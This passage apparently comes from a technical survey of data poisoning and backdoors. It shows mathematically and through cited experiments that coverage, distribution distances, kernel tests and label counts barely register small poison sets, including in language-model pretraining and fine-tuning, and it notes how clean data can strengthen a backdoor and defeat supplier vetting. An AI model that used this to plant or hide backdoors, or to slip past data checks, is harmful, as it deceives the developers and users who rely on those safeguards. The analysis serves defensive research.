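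*An Empirical Comparison of a Dynamic Software Testability Metric* (Voas, Miller and Payne, 1993) reported similarly low odds for a version of a Boeing 737 automatic landing program that, as far as NASA knew, had never failed. For 43 of the program's 58 functions, it estimated that a random test would have at most a 1% chance of revealing a fault if the function contained one. Failed propagation is less common in some settings than these figures might suggest. Jahangirova and colleagues found essentially none when they tested individual Java methods containing real faults, and a rate of 11.4% when they tested a whole program.

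According to Stefani and colleagues, covering a cell meets only the execution condition. A backdoor makes the problem worse because the attacker controls the infection condition. A clean test in the right cell runs the same network, but the internal response that causes the wrong advice doesn't occur without the trigger, so more clean tests in that cell would reveal little. Once the trigger appears, propagation is very likely because the attacker trained the network to produce the target behaviour. Stefani and colleagues suggest adding deliberate faults to measure how well tests detect them, but the result would depend on whether those faults resembled the backdoor.

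Checking every answer is a stronger safeguard where engineers can do it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained nine VerticalCAS networks on a table of correct advisories, with 4,053,465 points per network. The table has an entry for every point on the grid, so coverage is 100% by construction and would remain 100% if an attacker changed 20 of the labels. The researchers also compare each network's answer with the table at every point. Where the network is wrong, they store the correct advisory in a smaller table, which the finished system checks before it uses the network.

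If an attacker had poisoned only the training copy, this comparison would expose any wrong advisory at a grid point, and the stored answer would override it. But the network would pass the comparison if the attacker had changed the original table, because it would match the false entries. The guarantee applies only at the grid points, not between them, and it depends on a complete list of correct answers, which engineers can calculate for VerticalCAS but not for a camera that has to recognise road signs.

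## Comparing distributions: a suite of 1,600 driving scenarios

Added poison can make a representativeness score worse, which could not happen with the coverage metric for VerticalCAS. But the change is small, and a short proof gives its maximum size. The metric that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues developed at the University of Warwick is a good test case because they published enough numbers to calculate the effect of a few poisoned scenarios.

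### A suite, a reference and two distances

A scenario suite is a collection of described driving situations that engineers use to train or test a system. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues compare the suite with the part of the target operational domain (the real-world conditions a vehicle may meet) that lies inside the operational design domain (ODD). Their 32 categories use the same four factors as the road-sign dataset, except that adverse weather replaces rain and highways replace rural roads. They also add a fifth factor, light or heavy traffic.

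Their example suite has 1,600 synthetic scenarios. They started from assumed real-world frequencies, such as 60% highway driving and 65% daytime driving, then increased the weight of difficult conditions by a factor of 1.4 for adverse weather, 1.3 for urban roads, and less for night, heavy traffic and low speed. About 51 of the scenarios combine all five conditions, compared with about 27 at the assumed frequencies.

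The main distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. An event here is any set of categories. For distributions A and B with shares a_k and b_k in category k, the formula is

D_TV(A, B) = ½ Σ |a_k − b_k|.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no category in common. The second distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with their midpoint, m_k = (a_k + b_k) ÷ 2:

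D_JS(A, B) = ½ Σ a_k ln(a_k ÷ m_k) + ½ Σ b_k ln(b_k ÷ m_k).

Nobody knows the real-world frequencies exactly, so the reference is an estimate. It combines a prior belief about the 32 shares with observed counts. The prior has a strength, n₀, which works like a number of imaginary observations. If the prior share of category k is y_k, and c_k of n real observations fall into it, the estimated share is

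(n₀y_k + c_k) ÷ (n₀ + n).

The right strength is also uncertain, so Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues vary n₀ from 5 to 20. The total variation distance between suite and reference is 0.00227 at n₀ = 10 and ranges from 0.00114 to 0.00452 across all the values they consider. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.00004. They conclude that the suite is highly representative.

### The most that poison can move the distance

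Let P be the distribution of the clean data and Q the distribution of the poison. If the poisoning rate is ε, the mixed dataset has the distribution M = (1 − ε)P + εQ. Subtracting P from both sides gives M − P = ε(Q − P) in every category, and therefore

D_TV(M, P) = ε × D_TV(Q, P) ≤ ε.

The last step holds because a total variation distance is never more than 1.

The proof holds whichever features the engineers record. Suppose they add a sixth factor, "sticker", and every poisoned scenario has a sticker while no clean one does. P and Q then don't overlap, so D_TV(Q, P) = 1 and the mixed data is exactly ε away from the clean data. This is the largest distance possible, even with a feature that identifies the trigger perfectly.

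In practice, engineers compare the dataset with a reference R because they don't have P. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so poison changes the distance to R by at most ε in either direction. If a suite has too few night scenarios, an attacker can even improve its score by adding poisoned ones, which bring the suite closer to R.

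The same argument works for all f-divergences, a family of distances that includes both Warwick measures. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) prove that when two mixtures have the same weights, the divergence between them is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their matching parts. Clean data is a mixture of P with itself, so poison moves the data away from P by at most ε times the divergence between Q and P. For defence, Rose and Oprea train on randomised versions of a dataset and use the theorem to limit how far corrupted examples can shift those versions, which lets them prove that some predictions will not change.

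### Features that the engineers don't record

Leaving out features can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it. Every event defined by the recorded features is also an event in the full data, but many events in the full data cannot be defined once a feature is missing. The largest difference in probability over the smaller set of events therefore cannot exceed the largest difference over the full set.

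Most camera data is lost in this way. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of conditions that people describe, such as weather and road features, from the distribution of pixels a camera outputs.

If the poison has the same mix of recorded conditions as the clean data, the recorded distance is zero for any ε. An attacker who alters existing images instead of adding new ones leaves every recorded count unchanged, whether they alter five images or 500.

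Checking factors one at a time misses even more. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe an attack that changes how often two features occur together but not how often either occurs. For two yes-or-no features, it raises the shares of "both" and "neither" by x and lowers each of the two mixed shares by x, so each feature's total stays the same. The attack isn't a backdoor, because it distorts a generative model's output without a trigger, but the same arithmetic applies here.

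Suppose ten of 1,600 scenarios show a sticker and half of all scenarios have the target label, including five of the ten. An attacker gives the target label to the other five stickered scenarios and removes it from five without stickers. As with datasets A and B in the ten-row table, the totals don't change, but the share of stickered scenarios with the target label rises from 50% to 100%. A full table of stickers against labels would show the change, but the total variation distance on that table is only 10 ÷ 1,600 = 0.00625, the share of scenarios the attacker altered.

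Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by the information a simple detector would need about the clean data: its size, the frequency of each feature, or the frequency of each pair of features. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. The attacker can also pick features that nobody has labelled. The researchers judge such a detector infeasible in practice.

### Why the Jensen–Shannon divergence moves even less

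When poison falls into categories that already contain clean data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with the square of ε. For small ε it is approximately

D_JS(M, P) ≈ (ε² ÷ 8) × Σ (q_k − p_k)² ÷ p_k.

The formula has no term linear in ε because the shares always add up to 1, so gains in some categories and losses in others cancel to first order.

If five poisoned scenarios out of 1,600 all fall into one of 32 equally likely categories, the sum is 31 and the divergence is about 0.00004, compared with a total variation distance of 0.0030. Halving the share of poisoned scenarios would halve the total variation distance but cut the divergence to a quarter.

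If the poison falls into an empty category, the approximation would divide by zero, so it fails. The divergence is then close to (ε ÷ 2) × ln 2, or about 0.0011, some 30 times as large. This might happen if an engineer includes "sticker" as a factor. But the first five scenarios from any harmless rare condition would raise the divergence by the same amount.

### Five poisoned scenarios and chance variation

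Five poisoned scenarios in 1,600 make up a fraction ε = 0.0031 of the suite, so they can move the total variation distance by at most 0.0031. Whether an engineer would notice that change depends on how much the distance varies without any poison.

A random sample of 1,600 scenarios from 32 equally likely categories will rarely have exactly 50 in each. The average error in one category's share is about √(2p(1 − p) ÷ πn), where p = 1/32 and n = 1,600, which comes to 0.0035. Adding this over the 32 categories and halving gives an expected distance of about 0.055, nearly 18 times the most that the five poisoned scenarios can contribute. Across clean samples, the distance would typically vary by about 0.007 around that average, more than twice the poison's maximum effect.

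The total also isn't simply the sum of the two amounts. If all five poisoned scenarios fall into the same category, they sometimes fill a chance shortage there instead of creating a surplus, so on average the measured distance would rise by less than 0.0005.

A larger dataset helps only if the number of poisoned scenarios grows too. Chance variation shrinks as 1/√n, but the share made up by a fixed number of poisoned scenarios shrinks faster, as 1/n. In a suite of 160,000, the chance distance would be about 0.0055 and five poisoned scenarios would contribute at most 0.00003, making their maximum effect ten times smaller relative to chance than in the suite of 1,600. If the attacker kept the poisoned share ε at 0.0031, the maximum effect would match the chance distance at roughly half a million scenarios, but the poison would reach that maximum only if it had an unusual mix of recorded conditions.

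The Warwick example has no chance variation of this kind because Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues multiplied each category's probability by 1,600 and rounded the result instead of drawing scenarios at random. Data collected on real roads would have this variation, along with errors in the reference. A mistake of one percentage point in the real-world share of bad weather could move the distance by 0.01, three times as much as the poison does.

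### A reference that may contain the suite

The published distances are suspiciously small. If the reference came from 1,600 independent observations of real driving, chance alone would produce a distance of several hundredths, even for a perfect suite. Deliberately giving difficult conditions extra weight should increase the distance further.

One explanation is that the researchers updated the reference with the suite's own counts. Write s_k for the suite's share of category k, so that c_k = 1,600 × s_k. Putting this into the formula for the reference and subtracting gives a difference of

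(s_k − y_k) × n₀ ÷ (n₀ + 1,600)

in each category. The distance between suite and reference is then the distance between suite and prior, multiplied by n₀ ÷ (n₀ + 1,600). A suite–prior distance of 0.366 fits three of the four published values:

| Prior strength n₀ | n₀ ÷ (n₀ + 1,600) | Multiplied by 0.366 | Published distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.0062 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
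| 15 | 0.0093 | 0.0034 | 0.0031 |
| 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

The Jensen–Shannon values fit too, rising from 0.00001 to 0.00004 when n₀ doubles from 10 to 20, as expected of a quantity that depends on the square. The paper's wording also suggests this. It uses the same symbols for the suite's counts and the observed counts, and it attributes the larger distances at higher n₀ to the reference depending less on "the observed scenario frequencies".

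This is still an inference, because Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues don't state where the observed counts came from, and their method section describes sampling from real operation. Under this explanation, the printed inputs also don't fully reproduce the printed results. The value at n₀ = 15 is off, and the printed frequencies and weights give a suite–prior distance of about 0.106, not 0.366.

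If the explanation is right, the metric can hardly give a bad score. At n₀ = 10, the distance could never exceed 10 ÷ 1,610 = 0.0062, even for 1,600 copies of a single scenario. The reference would include any poisoned scenarios along with the rest of the suite, so five of them could change the distance by at most 0.0062 × 0.0031, or about 0.00002, instead of 0.0031.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues write that the suite and the estimate of real conditions often come from the same limited real-world dataset, and that treating them as independent can conceal shared biases. They plan to address this in future work. Poison behaves like any other shared bias. If the same contaminated source makes up a share ε of both the suite and the estimate, the poison cancels when engineers subtract one distribution from the other, and the distance between them shrinks to (1 − ε) times its original value.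 The poisoned suite therefore looks very slightly more representative than the clean one.

Engineers could avoid this by using separate sources for the reference. The paper suggests national traffic surveys and weather archives, which a supplier of road images would find hard to alter. These sources can show how often it rains on rural roads, but not how often stop signs have stickers.

### Kernel tests on image embeddings

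One could object that 32 categories are too crude and that a stronger statistical test would catch the poison. Two-sample tests check whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, and some need no list of conditions. Engineers can use a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, then compare the embeddings of the training data with those of a reference dataset they believe to be free of poison.

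A popular choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives a high value when two images are similar. The squared distance is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them:

MMD²(A, B) = E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(a, b)] + E[k(b, b′)].

MMD is the distance between the averages of the two sets in a space that the kernel defines. The average of a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so the earlier proof applies and MMD(M, P) = ε × MMD(Q, P). A better embedding may increase the distance between the poisoned and clean images, but that distance is still multiplied by ε. For a non-negative kernel with a maximum of K, the MMD between any two distributions is at most √(2K). With K = 1, five poisoned images in 1,600 can therefore change the MMD by at most about 0.0044.

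*Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2024) gives the matching limit for actual samples. Replacing one example changes the measured MMD by at most √(2K) ÷ n, where n is the size of the smaller set. The paper also shows that the smallest MMD a test can reliably detect, in the worst case, is proportional to 1/√n. For 1,600 images that is 0.025 times a constant, compared with 0.0044 for the five poisoned images. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the constant, but it suggests that poison starts to stand out from chance at around √1,600 = 40 images.

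Schrab and Kim want their test to ignore corrupted data. The user chooses a number r, and the test raises its threshold enough that no set of r altered examples can cause a false alarm. For r = 5 and K = 1, the threshold rises by 0.0088. This is sensible for a scientist who doesn't want a few bad records to spoil a comparison, but it would make the test ignore the few altered examples that are an engineer's only evidence of a backdoor.

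Poison can still be detected in principle, because the ε bound limits only distances that average over a whole dataset. Methods that examine single examples or small groups can do better. A random sample of 1,600 from the mixed distribution has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one poisoned example, and an engineer who knew that stickers never occur in clean data would need only one to detect the poisoning.

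### Recent experiments on shifted and poisoned images

Several recent studies use kernel tests to detect altered images, but this is easier than finding a few poisoned examples in a large training set. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reruns earlier experiments that compare the MMD with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which check for differences in one number at a time. The test data contained 10%, 50% or 100% altered images. Adversarial changes, small alterations that an attacker calculates to fool a model, were the hardest single type to detect at low shares. Even 10% is 32 times the rate of five in 1,600. *USAD* (2026) also applies two-sample tests to adversarial images, but the model receives those images after training.

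*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) comes closer to the problem. To show how inconspicuous a trigger is, it measures the MMD between the embeddings of clean images and those of the same images with the trigger. In the notation above, this is MMD(Q, P), because every image in one set has the trigger. In a dataset where only one image in 320 had the trigger, the distance would be 1/320 as large.

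Dividing the data by label makes ε larger. If the five poisoned scenarios share a label with only 100 clean ones, they make up 4.8% of that group, compared with 0.31% of the whole suite. That share is fifteen times as large, but chance variation is also greater in a small group, so the poison stands out only about four times as clearly. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) uses the MMD this way. It treats the examples with the attacker's label as a mixture of two subgroups and looks for a label whose score is far from the others.

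A newer method, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also works label by label. It trains a classifier on the suspect data and takes each image's internal representation from it. It then reconstructs that representation as closely as possible from a weighted average of the representations of trusted images with the same label. The residual is the part the average can't reproduce. Ordinary images can have large residuals too, so the method looks for labels where many residuals point in the same direction.

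With 30 trusted images per class, it found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average in each of three datasets, and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. The twelve attacks typically poisoned 1% or 5% of the data. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, 1% is 500 images, or about 9% of the target class once the attacker has relabelled them. With only five poisoned images, the shared direction that the method looks for would be much weaker. The method also assumes that the attack has a single target class. At a 1% poisoning rate, a false-alarm rate close to 2% would flag more clean images than poisoned ones, though this matters little if engineers only want to delete suspect images. After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

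Detection can work at much lower poisoning rates when a method compares each example with its neighbours. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn to match images with captions. Poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough for an almost perfect attack on these models, and by the ε bound, it changes the total variation distance by at most 0.0001. But in the poisoned model's learned representations, the poisoned examples lay in much sparser regions than clean ones, and standard outlier detectors found them easily. The paper also reports the discovery of an accidental backdoor in CC3M, a public web dataset with millions of images. The method needs no description of the trigger, but it requires a model already trained on the data.

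Other detectors need examples of the attack. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on image embeddings to separate poisoned images from normal ones, and tested them on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack. They propose adding detectors as new attacks appear, but a new attack could go undetected until someone has collected examples of it.

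*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) compares two models instead of two datasets. One model trains on data known to be clean and the other on the same data with poison. Each model yields a set of plausible labels for an input, and the test flags the input if the two sets share no label. On German traffic signs with a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time and the test missed 27.1% of triggered images. At 0.1%, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and the test missed 2.2%. False alarms stayed below 0.2% in both cases.

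These rates understate how many images were poisoned, because the researchers chose new images to poison in every pass through the data. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.01% meant five images per pass, or up to 1,000 different images over 200 passes. Like STRIP, the test reveals the backdoor only on inputs that contain the trigger. Esfandiari and colleagues supplied 500 such inputs.

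## Counting labels and documents: poisoned face-recognition and language-model data

A few poisoned examples barely change the distance between distributions. But most backdoor attacks add examples to one label, so an engineer could instead count how many examples each label has. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered this check for a face-recognition dataset they had poisoned, and found that it didn't work.

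### Five, 57 and 115 images among 600,000

The dataset held about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, each frame labeled with the person's name. The attacker wanted the system to mistake someone else for a chosen target, and labeled every poisoned image with the target's name.

In the smallest attack, the trigger was a photograph of one person, and the five poisoned images were copies of it with slight random noise added. Other attacks used triggers that work on any face, such as glasses pasted over the eyes or a picture blended faintly into the whole image.

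| Poisoned images | Share of dataset | Trigger | Attack success | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | – | 97.83% |
| 5 | 0.0008% | One photograph | 100% | 97.50–97.85% |
| 57 | 0.01% | Medium-sized glasses | About 90% | 97.50–98.00% |
| 115 | 0.02% | Blended cartoon cat | 83.0% | 97.26% |
| 115 | 0.02% | Blended random pattern | 97.4% | 97.82% |

The five-image attack succeeded in all ten repetitions. The two blended attacks relied on a stronger version of the pattern at test time than in the training images. Some triggers needed more poisoned images. When Chen and colleagues blended large black-framed glasses faintly into 57 training images, the attack succeeded only 7.25% of the time. With 577 images, still less than 0.1% of the dataset, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for every pair of glasses they blended in this way.

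Test accuracy was a weak sign of the poisoning. The lowest accuracy for the five-image attack, 97.50%, amounts to about 42 more errors than the clean model made on 12,830 test images. Chen and colleagues report only one accuracy for the clean model, so it is unclear whether retraining on clean data would have made accuracy vary as much. In practice, an engineer would have no clean model for comparison.

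Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a mathematical reason for this stability. They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts data into two classes, a model simple enough to solve exactly. A small amount of poison shifts the neuron's scores for the two clean classes in opposite directions. The gains in one class offset the losses in the other, leaving a change proportional to the square of the poisoned fraction. If poisoning 1% of a class lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, poisoning 0.1% would lower it by only 0.001 points. The effects may not cancel as closely in real networks. In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by several percentage points.

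### Why the label counts looked normal

The label count failed because the clean counts were already "highly skewed", as Chen and colleagues put it. Some people had many more images than others, so a few dozen extra images under one name didn't stand out.

They also tried an outlier detector, which averaged all the training images and removed the 5% farthest from that average, about 30,000 images. None of the removed images were poisoned in either of the two kinds of attack they tested.

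How uneven must the counts be before they hide an attack? Suppose first that chance is the only cause of variation. Each of n examples belongs to a given class with probability p, independently of the others. One example adds either 1 or 0 to the class count, with a variance of p(1 − p). Variances of independent examples add up, so the count has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). If an attacker adds m examples to the class, the count rises by

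z = m ÷ √(np(1 − p))

standard deviations.

In a dataset of 50,000 images, a class that makes up 10% of the data has an expected count of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 67. Adding 50 poisoned images to the class raises its count by 0.75 standard deviations. A clean dataset would show a surplus at least that large about 23% of the time. The attacker could add about 130 images before the surplus reached the usual threshold of 1.96 standard deviations. Poisoning is easier to detect in small classes. If the class made up only 0.1% of the dataset, its standard deviation would be 7, and the same 50 images would raise its count by 7 standard deviations.

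The average person in the face dataset had about 468 images, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of 22. Five poisoned images add 0.2 standard deviations, 57 add 2.6 and 115 add 5.3. With 1,283 labels to check, at least one count would normally be more than three standard deviations above its mean by chance. Counting labels would therefore miss the attack with 57 images but should catch those with 115.

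The formula for the standard deviation doesn't hold here because the images were not independent. They came from at most 3,425 videos, or at least 175 frames per video on average, so one extra video of a person adds more images than any attack in the table. When examples arrive in batches of b, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √b. For b = 175 it rises from 22 to about 286, and even 115 poisoned images add only 0.4 standard deviations. The formula also requires the engineer to know each person's true share p, which nobody knows for a collection of online videos.

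### Datasets balanced by design

The exception is a dataset whose creators fixed the number of examples in each class. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images per class, so a class with 5,050 is plainly wrong. An engineer can make the same check if a supplier's delivery note lists the number of images in each class. The engineer would know which class to inspect, but not which 50 images to remove.

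An attacker can keep every count at 5,000 by replacing 50 images of the target class instead of adding to them, or by stamping the trigger on images that already have the target label.

Balancing the classes after collection to make a dataset fairer does not help, and it can amplify an attack on a small class. Because the counts were skewed, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per label in each pass through the data, whether or not the label was poisoned. If the target had 468 clean images and 57 poisoned ones, about ten of the 90 would be poisoned. If it had only 100 clean images and the same 57 poisoned ones, about 33 would be, roughly triple the share.

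### 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens

Developers usually train larger language models on more tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that attacking a larger model still takes about the same number of poisoned documents, so the poison doesn't have to make up a fixed share of the data.

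The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each size received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount. The researchers hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each one contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

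Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of each training set, assuming 20 training tokens per model parameter. The last column compares the poison with chance variation in a corpus-wide statistic, scaled so that the smallest model's value is 1.

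| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share (ε) | Poison relative to chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.29 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.21 |

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Regardless of that rate, the attack had similar success in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The main exception was that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment.

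### Why a larger corpus hides the same poison better

The last column of the table follows from the formula for counts. Suppose an engineer tracks the share of documents in some category, such as medical text, and all m poisoned documents belong to it. The poisoned documents raise the category's count by m ÷ √(np(1 − p)) standard deviations. With m fixed, this shift shrinks as 1/√n, as it did for the driving scenarios. Going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens multiplies n by 21.7, so the statistic becomes √21.7 ≈ 4.7 times less sensitive.

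If documents average 1,000 tokens, the smaller corpus has 12 million documents and the larger has 260 million. Adding 250 documents to a category with a 1% share raises its count by 0.73 standard deviations in the smaller corpus and 0.16 in the larger. The poison also barely changes distances between whole distributions. By the ε bound, it can change the total variation distance of the larger corpus by at most 0.0000016.

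The engineer's choice to count documents matters here because tokens from the same document are not independent. The tokens of a medical article all count as medical, just as the frames of a video all show the same person. If every token were an independent draw, 420,000 extra tokens in the same category would look like a jump of 39 standard deviations in the smaller corpus. The real standard deviation is much larger, so the same increase is far fewer standard deviations.

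Web text also changes for reasons other than chance. If the category's share rose by 0.01 percentage points between two collections, the larger corpus would gain 26,000 such documents, about 100 times the number of poisoned ones. A shift like this doesn't average out in a larger corpus. It grows in proportion to the corpus size n, so a fixed number of poisoned documents shrinks relative to it as 1/n, by a factor of almost 22 between the two corpora. Counting one specific rare pattern can avoid this problem, because the expected count in clean data may be close to zero.

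Researchers have only partly explained why a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Seddik and Seddik's theory offers another partial explanation, which is that an attacker can compensate for rarer poison with a stronger trigger. For a model with fixed internal features, the required strength grows as the inverse square root of the poisoned fraction. For one that learns its own features, it grows only as the inverse fourth root. If the data grew 21.7-fold while the amount of poison stayed the same, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong in the first case but only 2.2 times in the second. The theory therefore still requires a stronger trigger as the poison is diluted, whereas the trigger phrase in the language-model experiments stayed the same at every size.

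### Fine-tuning and fading

Developers usually follow this first stage of training, called pretraining, with fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the success rates. By that formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and about 34 in the largest. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit almost as well, but the dependence on dataset size is clearly weak.

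The training settings had a larger effect than dataset size. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, was fine-tuned on the language-switching task, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, at every dataset size. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each batch adjusts the model, moved that threshold between 20 and 90. Knowing exactly how many poisoned examples a dataset contains is therefore not enough to tell whether the attack will succeed.

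Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of ordinary pretraining. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar procedure brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But the developers of a real system wouldn't know which behaviour to correct.

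When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually removed the backdoor, but when they put the same examples in random order, the backdoor lasted. Counts, coverage and distances are identical for both orders.

### Tests and limits in 2026

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Several experiments from 2026 support this limit. Their results mostly show that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but that number varies greatly.

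At the low end, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a small fine-tuning experiment in which 15 poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 23 for one with 1.5 billion.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more poisoned examples. They fine-tuned a tool-using model to make one extra, malicious tool call when a trigger was present. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, which they defined as one that succeeded at least 90% of the time. Even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than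 the Llama experiment, which covered a hundredfold range.

Training loss, an overall measure of how poorly a model fits its training data, also did not reliably indicate attack success in the same runs. Four runs with identical data but different random seeds ended with losses within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Clean data also helps an attacker keep a backdoor hidden, because a model trained on too much poisoned data often makes the malicious call on ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 backdoored models made the call on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 otherwise.

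In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder attack, in which the backdoor had to make a model run a particular computer command and survive several later stages of clean training. They pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 20.0% of prompts. With 0.0005% poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the figure was 1.4%, slightly higher than the 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Each result comes from a single training run.

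That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues used, for a much weaker effect. The two amounts are close in tokens, though, at about 500,000 and 420,000, because Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter. The comparison suggests that the required amount depends heavily on the behaviour and on later training. It doesn't show that the poisoned share matters, because Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens throughout.

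Some effects of poisoning do grow steadily with the share of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how often a model prefers one named entity to another after attackers have promoted it in public discussions. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, by 9.5 at 0.01% and by 18.6 at 0.1%. The attack shifts a general preference rather than the response to a rare trigger, so the poisoned text competes with all the other training text about the two entities.

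None of these 2026 experiments pretrained a model with more than 4 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models are still the largest in this group, but the leading commercial models are much larger.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in *Homeopathic Learning* in which clean data helps the attacker, so the number of poisoned examples is not all that matters.

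In one experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, requested under other names or none, which lowered the poisoning rate from 100% to 4.8%. With the added lists, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

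Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The name and the task of listing numbers always occur together, so the model can link German to either, and it tends to pick the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. When the clean and poisoned tasks match exactly, the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger sets off is

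L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. The researchers chose these constants to show the shape of the curve, so the closeness to 72% is not independent evidence.

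The effect has limits. Among 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. Adding more clean lists weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German. With enough poisoned lists, the backdoor could work without any clean data.

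Other studies that Clarke and colleagues review found that clean data weakens an attack. In one, poisoning less than about 5% of a human-preference dataset did not create a backdoor that worked on all requests. So the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not constant in every kind of training.

The number-list result undermines the common precaution of fine-tuning a test model on a new supplier's data before accepting it. Suppose a company does this with 5,000 examples and the test model behaves normally. The company then mixes the examples with 100,000 similar ones of its own, which lowers the supplier's share of the data to less than 5% and creates the backdoor that the test was meant to find.

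## Coverage measured inside the network: a test on handwritten digits

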